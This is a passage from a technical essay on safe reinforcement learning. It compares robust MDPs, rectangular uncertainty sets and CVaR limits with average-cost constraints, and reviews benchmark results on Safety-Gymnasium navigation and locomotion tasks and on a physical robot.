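For example, suppose engineers run policy B 20 times on the real system and see two bad episodes. At 95% confidence, using the usual large-sample approximation, the probability of a bad episode is between about 2% and 28%, so B's robust expected cost is 28, which is over the budget. If they see 10 bad episodes in 100, the range narrows to between 5% and 17%, and B passes with a robust expected cost of 17. But a limit of 25 on CVaR at α = 0.1 rejects B even when the engineers know the exact probability of a bad episode.

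### Letting nature choose separately in each state

To find the best policy, the robust theory adds one step to the Bellman equation. If U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions after action a in state s, the lowest robust cost from s onwards is:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ · max over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) · V(s′) }

The agent chooses an action, and the outcome then follows the worst distribution allowed for that action. When the sets of allowed distributions are built from counts, finding the worst one takes only a simple one-dimensional search. Nilim and El Ghaoui calculate that this multiplies the computing needed for an ordinary problem by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the accuracy required. They describe robustness as requiring practically no extra computing.

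The equation is correct only if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the transition probabilities in one state place no limits on those in other states. Iyengar took the idea from economics and criticised an early version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work for overlooking its importance.

A small example shows the effect of the assumption. A drone has to fly past two buildings. The wind will blow from one direction all day, either west or east, but nobody knows which. A west wind pushes the drone towards the first building, and an east wind pushes it towards the second. Either way, the expected cost is 20. A longer route avoids both buildings and always costs 24.

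| Wind at the first building | Wind at the second building | Cost of direct route | Cost of longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | West | 20 | 24 |
| East | East | 20 | 24 |
| East | West | 0 | 24 |
| West | East | 40 | 24 |

Only the first two rows can happen, so the direct route is better and meets a limit of 25. A rectangular set that allows either wind at each building must include all four rows, which raises the direct route's worst case to 40. The drone then takes the longer route to guard against weather that cannot occur.

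Including the impossible rows makes the problem solvable because the worst wind at each building can be chosen independently of the wind at the other. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the end of the flight, one state at a time. If the wind must stay the same all day, the worst wind at the first building depends on what that wind would do at the second, so the algorithm cannot solve either state alone.

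The rectangularity assumption makes policies cautious whenever one unknown affects many states. If the direct route passed ten buildings, with five exposed to each wind, its true worst case would be 100, but under the assumption it would be 200. Iyengar conceded that the assumption is not always appropriate.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which the assumption also stops the agent from benefiting from experience. In everyday terms, the agent keeps returning to a room with two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The return it can guarantee depends on what nature may choose, as the next table shows for γ = 0.9.

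| What nature may choose | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| What each button does, separately | 0 |
| Which button is the good one, again at each visit | 2.37 |
| Which button is the good one, once and for all | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because the agent knows the wiring | 4.74 |

If nature chooses separately for each state and action, it can make both buttons useless. If it must leave one button working but can change which one between visits, the agent can press each with probability ½ and expect half the reward. If the working button stays the same, the agent can press one at random, see whether it works, and choose correctly from then on. This policy needs memory, which the robust Bellman equation doesn't provide for.

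### What is hard without rectangularity

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) showed that even calculating the worst-case performance of a given policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

One proof, which Grand-Clément adapts from work by Joel Goh and colleagues, uses an agent that earns reward only in its home state and makes no choices. The set allows certain moves between states and requires the probabilities of moving into each state to add up to one, just like the probabilities of moving out. Nature chooses the probabilities to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. At best, it could send the agent through every other state before letting it return, but this requires a route that visits each state exactly once. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

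If the uncertainty set is a short list of models, evaluating a policy is easy, because one can test it on each model in turn. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a policy even close to the best one is NP-hard for finite sets of models.

Researchers have therefore looked for weaker assumptions that keep the problem solvable. With s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state but not for each action. For example, it may swap the two buttons but not disable both. With r-rectangularity, a few underlying factors determine all the transitions, and nature chooses each factor separately. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for tractability and concluded that only s-rectangular models are tractable in full generality,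 though they describe many others as weakly tractable.

The drone example satisfies neither state-by-state version of rectangularity, because the same wind blows at both buildings. A designer can either assume rectangularity anyway and accept the extra caution, or list the two possible winds and use an algorithm that isn't guaranteed to find a good policy, though it probably will with only two models and a handful of states.

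### CVaR as a worst case over models

The failed decomposition of CVaR started from a correct formula, which links limiting the tail exactly to guarding against a wrong model. CVaR is the highest *mean* cost that nature can produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes within a limit:

CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of E[ ξ · C ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ is the factor by which nature multiplies each outcome's probability. The second condition makes the new probabilities sum to one. For policy B at α = 0.1, this factor can be at most 10. Nature raises the bad outcome's probability from 0.1 to 1 and lowers the good outcome's from 0.9 to 0. The mean cost is then 100, which is B's CVaR.

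In the earlier example, the probability of a bad episode can rise from 0.1 to as much as 0.3, a factor of 3. B's robust expected cost of 30 is therefore also its CVaR at α = 1/3.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended the link to episodes with many steps in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. An adversary may change the probabilities at every step, but the product of its multipliers along any path must be at most 1/α. At α = 0.01, it can multiply one probability on a path by 100, two by 10 each, or a hundred by about 1.05 each. They proved that the highest mean cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the whole episode's cost.

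The product rule separates CVaR from a rectangular worst case, in which nature gets its full allowance again at every step. In the earlier delivery robot example, the road is blocked with probability 0.1, and the shortcut round the block then goes wrong with probability 0.1, at a cost of 200. With a total allowance of 10, nature can raise the probability of this outcome from 0.01 to 0.1, for a mean cost of 20, which is the shortcut's CVaR. With an allowance of 10 at each of the two steps, nature can make the outcome certain, for a mean cost of 200, which is the shortcut's nested risk. Chow and colleagues credit Osogami with showing that such nested risk measures correspond to robust problems with rectangular sets.

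The link between CVaR and robustness to modelling errors has been presented as a reason to use CVaR, since one measure covers both bad luck and a wrong model. But the same safety margin cannot fully cover both. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 5% of simulated episodes and zero in the rest. Its CVaR at α = 0.1, the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, is 50. If the true probability of the 100 cost is 10%, the true CVaR is 100, twice the simulated figure.

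Suppose a designer wants to limit the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes under any model that at most doubles the simulated probabilities. The formula gives an allowance of 10 × 2 = 20, so the designer can limit the average cost of the worst twentieth of episodes in the simulator. For the policy above, that average is 100, the correct value.

The remedy has a more serious limitation. Nature can make simulated outcomes up to 20 times more likely, but it cannot add outcomes that the simulator never produces. Policy A's simulated cost is always 10, so its CVaR is 10 for every α, and no choice of α would reveal the risk from the slippery floor. Detecting that risk requires including a model with less grip in the uncertainty set.

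### When the cost limit must hold under every model

A robust constrained Markov decision process applies the worst case to both reward and cost:

maximise min over P in U of E_P[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

subject to max over P in U of E_P[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

The model that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for cost. Suppose a drone's policy earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 10 in a headwind, and a reward of 8 at a cost of 40 in a tailwind. If the cost budget is 25, the policy exceeds it in a tailwind, but a careless version of the Lagrangian method might never detect this. If the method subtracts λ = 0.1 times the cost from the reward and then picks the model with the lowest result, it gets 4 − 1 = 3 for the headwind and 8 − 4 = 4 for the tailwind. It therefore trains on the headwind, where the cost is well under the budget, and lowers λ further.

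The correct calculation takes the reward from the headwind and the cost from the tailwind. The Lagrangian method is convenient for ordinary constrained problems because the agent maximises a single reward in a single environment, but here the reward and the cost come from different environments. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that, for this reason, the standard proof no longer shows that the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

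Kitamura and colleagues also show that policy gradient methods, the usual way to train a policy, can get stuck even with the right weight on the constraint. These methods improve a policy by small changes, each in the direction that raises its score fastest. In their two-model example, a small change improves the main objective in one model and worsens the constraint in the other. The two effects cancel, so the algorithm stays where it is, although a large change would improve the combined score. When γ is close to 1, the loss is at least about 19% of the largest possible total cost.

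Their alternative uses the epigraph form of the problem, which sets a target for the main objective and treats it as one more limit. The algorithm then searches for a policy that meets every limit. Each update works only on the limit that the policy currently misses by the most, in the model that is worst for that limit, so the algorithm never adds up gradients from different models. If it finds a suitable policy, it tightens the target, and otherwise it relaxes the target. Each adjustment halves the range of possible targets, which quickly narrows down the best one.

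Kitamura and colleagues tested the epigraph method on small, randomly generated environments with five cost limits. The uncertainty set was a list of five models in one setting and a rectangular set around a single model in another. A third setting had no uncertainty. The epigraph method quickly found policies that met the limits in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to do so with the rectangular set, and a version that averages its successive policies failed with the five models.

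The 2024 paper also claimed to present the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for these problems. In 2026, Kitamura and a different group of colleagues showed that this claim was wrong, and the original paper now has an erratum.

The proof mistakenly treated a choice between worst-case models as if nature could blend them. For example, suppose x can be any number between −1 and 1. If y must be either −1 or 1, setting x = y always makes xy equal to 1. If y can also be anything in between, choosing y = 0 keeps xy at zero. The proof relied on both cases giving the same answer.

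Kitamura and colleagues also give a robust problem with three states and two models in which the gradient method fails. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1. If the method starts at the first policy and takes small steps, it always stays close to that policy. Two models can be equally bad and require opposite changes to the policy, so working on one worst case at a time does not remove the conflict between them.

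No better algorithm can restore the guarantee in general. Kitamura and colleagues prove that, even with rectangular sets of models, it is NP-hard to find a nearly optimal policy for robust constrained problems, and also NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets all the limits. Rectangularity stops helping because the worst case now includes the choice of which limit to test, and that choice must be the same in every state. This links the states again, much as the wind did.

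The practical consequences are less severe than this suggests. The 2024 experiments are still evidence that the epigraph method can work on small problems. With one cost limit and a rectangular set, a designer can also use the robust Bellman equation to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. If even that policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. But the designer no longer has any assurance of getting nearly the most reward that the limit allows.

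### Averaging over models, with more weight on the bad ones

Robust training is also awkward in practice because the algorithm has to find the worst model repeatedly, which usually takes a range of simulators or a second agent that interferes during training. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents a method that needs neither.

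One approach replaces the uncertainty set with a probability distribution over models. At each step, the algorithm calculates the expected future cost under several models and combines the results with a risk measure that gives more weight to the worse ones. It treats rewards the same way. Because it still takes an ordinary average over the random outcomes within each model, it is cautious about which model is true but not about unlucky outcomes under a given model.

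Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a constrained problem under the worst-case probabilities of the models, within limits that depend on the risk measure. The proof uses the same kind of reweighting as the formula for CVaR, but applies it to models instead of outcomes. The algorithm protects against these worst-case probabilities without having to search for them.

The models all come from a single training environment. When the agent moves from one state to another, the algorithm randomly stretches or shrinks the change in each part of the state by up to 20%. If a robot moved 10 centimetres, for example, the algorithm considers moves of 8 to 12 centimetres. It samples five such variations and sorts them by estimated cost. In the main experiments, the worst variation gets about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%.

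In the experiments' five simulated tasks, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart or make a two- or four-legged robot walk or run. Each episode had 1,000 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step and a budget of 100. Queeney and Benosman trained each method five times per task, then tested the policies in environments with altered physics. In the next table, reward and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which limits average cost in the training environment.

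| Method | Policies within the cost limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Varied models, more weight on bad ones | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Varied models, equal weight | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomisation, relevant parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

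Domain randomisation trains the agent in many versions of a simulator and optimises its average performance across them. The adversary was a second agent that took control 5% of the time during training and tried to raise the cost.

An agent trained with standard safe reinforcement learning learned to respect a cost limit in one environment, but stayed within that limit only about half the time after the physics changed. This is strong evidence for guarding against a wrong model of the world.

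Most of the improvement seems to come simply from considering varied models. Giving them equal weight raised the share of safe policies from 51% to 74%, and giving the bad ones more weight added another 6 percentage points. The extra weight added 16 points when the two-legged robot walked, but when it ran, the equal-weight version was safer by 3 points.

Training against an adversary was slightly safer overall because all its policies for the four-legged robot stayed within the limit. Queeney and Benosman's method was safer on the other three tasks. It also never gives an adversary control during training, which matters if the agent is learning on a real machine.

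Even so, one policy in five exceeded the limit, which in any case applied only to average cost.

### Models outside the set

All these methods protect only against the models their designers thought to include. With domain randomisation, 76% of policies stayed within the limit when training varied the parameter that later changed, but only 55% did when training varied a different parameter. That is little better than the 51% for agents trained in one environment.

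Defenders can reply that the set can be built from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use past observations to build a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The worst-case performance over that region is then a guarantee that holds with at least the same probability. This addresses errors caused by too little data, as with policy B's 20 trial runs.

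It does not solve the problem of inaccurate simulators, however, because the observations have to come from the environment in which the agent will work. If B's bad episodes occur 10% of the time in the simulator and 30% of the time in reality, more simulated episodes shrink the confidence region around 10% and make the guarantee less likely to hold in reality.

Queeney and Benosman's results partly address this concern. Their method used no information about which parameter would change. It crudely stretched and shrank every movement, yet it still produced more safe policies than randomising the wrong parameter did. General-purpose variation can evidently protect against some changes that nobody specified. But these tests changed only the physics of a familiar robot, and stretching its movements by 20% would not prepare it for an obstacle absent from training.

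Rectangular sets also protect against changes in the environment during an episode, which their critics tend to overlook. These sets allow the worst-case transition probabilities to differ at every step, so the guarantee still holds when the environment changes, as long as every transition stays within the set. The drone's longer route would be justified if the wind did change direction between the two buildings.

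The best reply is probably that the same objection applies more strongly to every other kind of limit. A mean, CVaR or failure probability calculated from one simulator is a robust limit with only one model in its set. Adding a second model cannot make the limit less protective, and an outside reviewer can challenge specific models on the list. For example, someone who knows the factory could ask why every model assumes dry floors.

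## Does a limit on the average control the worst episodes in practice?

With an average limit of 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average up to 250. This is a mathematical upper bound, and trained agents might stay far below it. Tetteh and Fleming, whose work is the source of policy B, measured how close trained agents come to it.

The experiment used five standard algorithms that limit expected cost: CPO, FOCOPS (the method of Zhang and colleagues), and Lagrangian versions of SAC, PPO and TRPO. The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In PointGoal1 and the more crowded PointGoal2, a simple robot has to reach a series of goals without crossing hazards. In PointButton1, it has to press the right button among moving obstacles. The cost budget was 25. After a million training steps, each policy ran for 100 test episodes, each with a new layout. Its CVaR at α = 0.1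 was the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes.

| Algorithm | Task | Training runs | Average return | Average cost | Average cost of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
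| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

In every row of the table, the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget of 25, far above a CVaR limit set at the same value. But the average cost over all episodes also exceeds 25 in eight of the nine rows. Those eight rows mostly show that the algorithms failed to bring the average down to the limit within a million steps, so they are poor evidence about how well meeting the limit would control the worst episodes.

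The test itself may also have added some error. Tetteh and Fleming had each policy take its average action in every state, but several of these algorithms train a policy that samples its actions from a distribution. For those algorithms, the tested policy was not quite the one that was trained to satisfy the constraint.

### Policies that did meet the limit

Only the row for CPO on PointGoal1 isolates the weakness of limiting average cost. The average there is 19, which is within the limit, but the worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost, while the other 90% averaged less than 6.

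Tetteh and Fleming found two similar cases on PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst tenth. For OQ-SAC, which they developed, the averages were 20 and 204. The average over the worst tenth can be at most ten times the overall average. OQ-SAC reached that limit, allowing for rounding, so practically all its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes.

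OQ-SAC, however, was trained without a limit on average cost. It penalizes the agent for the predicted cost of the worst quarter of outcomes, using a fixed weight, so its results are not evidence against training with an average limit. Its result on PointPush1 does show that reporting average cost can hide very high costs in the worst episodes, even when the algorithm was designed to avoid them.

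These three policies also barely did the task. CPO's return was 2.9 when other algorithms reached about 25, and both returns on PointPush1 were about zero. *SafeDreamer* (2023) points out that the robot starts each episode clear of obstacles, so it can avoid cost by staying where it is. A policy with no return and a worst tenth of 76 is worse than a robot that stays still by any of the criteria. The limit on average cost permits such a policy but does not favor it over staying still.

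### Stricter limits on the same tasks

If the criterion were the main problem, a stricter one should help. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds, in 38 configurations with one training run each:

- A network predicted whether the agent could still avoid a violation. Where it could, the agent pursued reward, and elsewhere it only tried to reduce danger.
- The agent observed its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, and received a penalty in place of reward once it had overspent.
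- The Lagrange multiplier responded to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of their mean. (The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so this is a noisy signal.)
- A critic predicted 32 quantiles of future cost in each state, and the agent paid for the highest of them.

None of these approaches brought the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes within the limit. On PointGoal1, return fell towards zero as the penalties rose, but this average stayed above about 130 and often increased. The PointButton1 experiments covered only the last two approaches, and the average stayed between 200 and 420.

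Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot needs to go, so that penalizing it for the hazards also discourages it from going there. That could explain why safe policies get little reward, but not why policies that get no reward are still unsafe. An agent under a heavy cost penalty should at least learn to stay still, so the training must be partly responsible.

### Speed limits were easier

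The results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 25 in every run on three of the tasks, and in four out of five runs on the fourth.

OQ-SAC adapts an earlier algorithm, ORAC. It uses three networks to predict reward and three to predict the distribution of cost. While collecting data, it shifts each action towards those that would be good if reward were higher and cost lower than estimated. This keeps the agent from ruling out risky-looking behaviour before trying it. The weight on the cost penalty is fixed for each task.

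Tetteh and Fleming also tested a variant that penalizes the average predicted cost instead of the worst quarter of predicted costs. The next table compares this variant with other methods on two of the tasks, giving the return and then the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

| Method | Cost that training penalised | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | Worst quarter | 2,868 / 0 | 877 / 1.0 |
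| OQ-SAC, averaging variant | Average | 2,948 / 0 | 1,246 / 0.5 |
| WCSAC, fixed price on cost | Worst tenth | 2,756 / 0 | 1,016 / 180 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit of 25 | Average | 3,255 / 597 | 1,164 / 97 |

The type of penalty does not predict which methods were safe. Penalising the average cost worked as well as penalising the tail, and WCSAC failed on Hopper although it targets the worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian failed on both tasks, but its average costs were 308 and 70, so it had also missed the limit on average cost. On Ant and Walker2d, the two tasks outside the table, the average cost of SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth was only 6 to 7.

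Lowering the limit on the average was another remedy. With a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, SAC-Lagrangian kept its worst tenth below 25, with returns of 1,693 and 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian did the same on Hopper with a limit of 5, but failed on HalfCheetah at every limit tried. These are single runs, but they are encouraging for limiting the average, because a limit of 5 on the mean guarantees only that the worst tenth averages no more than 50. Tetteh and Fleming did not try lower limits on any navigation task.

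### How often an episode is both safe and useful

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to how often episodes are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all its HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of its Walker2d episodes, with a median return of over 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

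This is useful to measure, but it explains little because it is nearly true by definition. If the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of no more than 25, at least nine in ten episodes have a cost of 25 or less. A policy with a safe tail and a good return must therefore have many safe episodes and get most of its return from them. This doesn't explain why such episodes were rare in navigation.

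One experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27, while the cost of its worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the cost of the worst tenth rose to 397. With two, the agent learned nothing useful, for unclear reasons, and the cost of its worst tenth was still 116.

Crowded layouts are clearly harder, but the experiment can't show that their tails are uncontrollable. OQ-SAC used the same penalty of 0.06 per unit of predicted cost throughout, and its training did not use the budget of 25. With that penalty, an agent may well score higher by cutting across a hazard than by going around it, even if there is only one and it is easy to avoid. The experiment also had only one run per setting.

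Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge the larger difficulty, which is that at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task but none did on any navigation task. Any other difference between the two groups of tasks could therefore be the cause. Most of their results come from three training runs, and each estimate of the tail uses ten episodes.

### PointGoal1 with more training

Newer results suggest that the tail in PointGoal1 can be controlled after all. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained several expected-cost algorithms on the task with eight hazards and a budget of 25. Training lasted three million steps instead of one million, and the robot had a range sensor with 90 rays. Each algorithm had five training runs, with 100 test episodes for each.

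Five existing algorithms that reuse stored experience had average costs of 21 to 27, so they met the average limit or came very close. Their returns were also 21 to 27, and most still performed the task. CPO again had a low return (7.1), with an average cost of 19.

Liu and colleagues do not report CVaR, but we can calculate an upper bound on it from the means and standard deviations they give. Some of the standard deviations are too large to describe differences between five training runs, so they must describe the spread across all 500 test episodes. By the bound built into Canary, the worst tenth of those episodes then averages at most the mean plus three standard deviations.

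Consider TD3-PID, which combines a standard learning algorithm with the controller of Stooke and colleagues:

| Limit on average cost | Average return | Average cost | Standard deviation | Worst 10% average at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23.9 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
| 15 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 14.3 | 54.4 |
| 5 | 22.8 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 24.4 |

With the limit at 25, the average cost is within budget, but the worst tenth of episodes can't be, because the mean and the large spread together rule this out. This shows the weakness of averages more clearly than anything in the first table, since the agent was also good at its task. Lowering the limit on the average to 5 brings the worst tenth within 25, which four kinds of stricter constraint had failed to do, and the agent still earns 95% as much reward.

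The choice of algorithm made a large difference. At the same limit of 5, SAC with the same controller earned only 11.4. CVPO earned 25.8 but exceeded the limit, with an average of 7.3.

*SafeDreamer* had already reported almost no cost on PointGoal1 and PointPush1, with as much reward as an unconstrained agent. Its agent learns a model of the environment from camera images and uses it to plan or to train its policy. Most versions limited average cost to 2, and an agent that meets this limit also averages at most 20 over its worst tenth of episodes. But the published averages come from only ten test episodes at a time, which is too few to verify a figure close to zero.

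Work on other tasks also suggests that the learning algorithm affects whether agents meet cost limits. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see through a camera, PPO with the controller of Stooke and colleagues consistently met the limits, while two other constrained versions of PPO exceeded them in several environments. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) attributes unstable training to oscillating multipliers. Its method damps these oscillations and met the limits on every task tested.

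### Caution where predictions disagree

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) ran a larger comparison in *BCPPO*, training seven algorithms five times on each of five tasks, for 175 runs in all. They replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial one that adds a small amount for large actions and an extra 5 or 10 whenever the agent's observations, taken together, exceed a threshold. They measured cost per step and used the worst of 20 test episodes as their measure of the tail.

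Of the 175 policies, 18 met the limit on average cost but exceeded it in the worst episode. That is a modest number, though many of the other policies also exceeded the average limit. The table gives the average cost per step, then the worst-episode cost per step, both averaged over five runs.

| Method | Goal1 (limit 0.65) | Push1 (limit 0.65) | Hopper (limit 0.0159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.461 / 2.013 | 0.435 / 1.332 | 0.089 / 0.099 |
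| CPO | 1.117 / 1.695 | 0.691 / 1.464 | 0.013 / 0.015 |
| FOCOPS | 2.358 / 3.463 | 2.290 / 6.203 | 0.138 / 0.180 |
| BCPPO | 0.123 / 0.173 | 0.098 / 0.198 | 0.012 / 0.013 |

PPO-Lagrangian on Push1 also met the average limit but not the tail limit. CPO on Hopper met both. In all the remaining results, these three methods exceeded the average limit.

BCPPO also limits only the average, yet it kept its worst episodes within the limit on all three tasks. It adds a penalty for uncertainty about future cost. Five networks, each trained on a different random selection of the data, predict the future cost of each action, and the penalty is larger for actions where their predictions differ more. BCPPO calculates the penalty with a formula from Louis Bachelier's 1900 work on option prices, which gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. Because BCPPO sets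 the threshold a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean prediction, the formula reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

That penalty accounts for uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, not chance. It is zero if all five networks agree that an action leads to disaster one time in ten. It also applies only when the weight on average cost is above zero, which happened in 14% of training updates overall and 0.1% on the Ant task.

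It is doubtful, then, that the penalty explains BCPPO's safer tail. In shorter training runs, Hou and colleagues removed it and compared the worst episodes:

| Version of BCPPO | Button1 (limit 0.65) | Push1 (limit 0.65) | Hopper (limit 0.0159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.414 | 0.515 | 0.007 |
| No disagreement penalty | 0.356 | 0.550 | 0.009 |
| Controller keeps accumulating error | 0.668 | 0.554 | 0.008 |

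Without the penalty, the method just limits average cost, using a carefully built controller, and the average cost of the worst episodes still stayed within the limit. The last row removes a safeguard that stops the controller from accumulating error while the weight on cost is already at its minimum or maximum. That change alone pushed Button1 over the limit. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no sign that the other methods did worse because they limit the average. Hou and colleagues note that they did not retune those methods for the artificial cost.

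### A tail limit on a real robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for limiting the tail of the cost distribution. Its method, VIA, trains a wheeled robot to cross a 10-metre square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step within half a metre of an obstacle, and the episode ends if it collides. VIA sets a limit of 10 on the cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

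After training, the policy is tested for how it would respond to sensor errors. For each state the robot visited, a program calculates guaranteed bounds on the actions the policy could choose if every sensor reading were off by up to 0.01. A simulation then tries nine actions from within those bounds, and the state counts as safe if none of them leads to a collision before the robot next chooses an action. A state that counts as safe could still lead to a collision, because the nine actions don't cover every possibility within the bounds.

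| Method | Limit | Collisions | Average cost | States judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15.0% | not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Average | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

VIA had the fewest collisions, and He and colleagues attribute its safety margins to the CVaR constraint, but the other results in the table do not support this. RCPO, which limits the average, had far fewer collisions than the two CVaR methods other than VIA. Those two methods also did worse on the sensor check than TD3, which had no safety limit.

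The experiment was also a weak test of average limits. Every average in the table is well below the budget of 10, so a limit on the average would hardly have constrained the agent. The cost function is a more basic problem. A collision ends the episode and stops further cost, so a robot that drives straight into an obstacle may incur cost for only a few steps. SAC-Lagrangian crashed in over a third of its episodes, yet its average cost was 3.52. A CVaR limit of 10 would not rule out crashes, since a policy could crash in every episode and stay within the limit.

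Better evidence for tail limits comes from varying α in VIA, which sets the share of worst episodes the algorithm targets. Collisions ended 12% of episodes when VIA targeted the worst 90%, which is almost the average, 10% when it targeted the worst half, and 1.7% when it targeted the worst tenth. Only the criterion changed, but each policy ran on just ten fixed pairs of start and goal. In addition, VIA's multiplier responds to average cost plus an estimate of VaR, and He and colleagues don't report the resulting CVaR.

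A physical robot using VIA collided in 8% of 500 trials, nearly five times the rate in simulation. But the share of states judged safe was 99.2%, almost the same as in simulation.

### Separating a poor criterion from poor training

Critics of average limits are right that a policy can meet one and still exceed the same budget in its worst episodes. The TD3-PID results on PointGoal1 show this for a capable agent, and the earlier results for SAC with an average limit show it for a less capable one. Reporting only a policy's average cost leaves out important information, and 100 test episodes are enough to reveal tails as bad as those in the first table.

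A tail limit would not necessarily have fixed those policies. Algorithms that target the tail failed to meet such a limit about as often as the others did, and the problems on navigation tasks seem to be largely training failures. On the one navigation task where the figures allow a check, a stricter limit on the average was enough to control the worst episodes.

That comparison lacks a second arm, in which the same algorithm limits CVaR directly. A useful experiment would train one algorithm on PointGoal1 for three million steps, with average limits of 25, 10, 5 and 2.5 in some runs and a CVaR limit of 25 in others. Each version would get the same amount of tuning, at least ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run. A parked robot meets all of these limits, so any version that misses its own limit has a training problem. The experiment would then compare returns among the versions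 that meet their own limits and whose worst tenth of episodes averages no more than 25. If the CVaR version has a clearly higher return than the best average-limited version, the problem is the use of an average limit. If their returns are about the same, a designer can keep the simpler average limit and lower it.

A small grid version of the task would remove the training problem, because linear programming can find the best policy under an average limit exactly. If the running cost is added to the state, linear programming can also find the best policy under a CVaR limit exactly at each candidate threshold. Any difference in return between the two solutions would be due to the criterion alone.

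## What stronger protection costs in data and performance

The experiment just described needs 1,000 test episodes per run because tail outcomes are rare. Tetteh and Fleming base each tail estimate on ten episodes, and Hou and colleagues base theirs on the worst of only 20. A policy that fails in 5% of its episodes has a 36% chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure.

Learning under a stricter limit can also take more data than learning under an average one, and the agent usually earns less reward.

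### Testing for rare failures

Estimates of tail cost from small samples tend to be too low. In 100 episodes, policy B has ten bad ones on average. If a sample contains only seven, the worst ten episodes average 70 instead of the true 100. If it contains 13, they average exactly 100, because only ten of them count. The estimate is too low in 45% of samples and never too high, and it averages about 88. The ordinary mean doesn't have this bias, because its errors in samples with seven and 13 bad episodes are equal and opposite.

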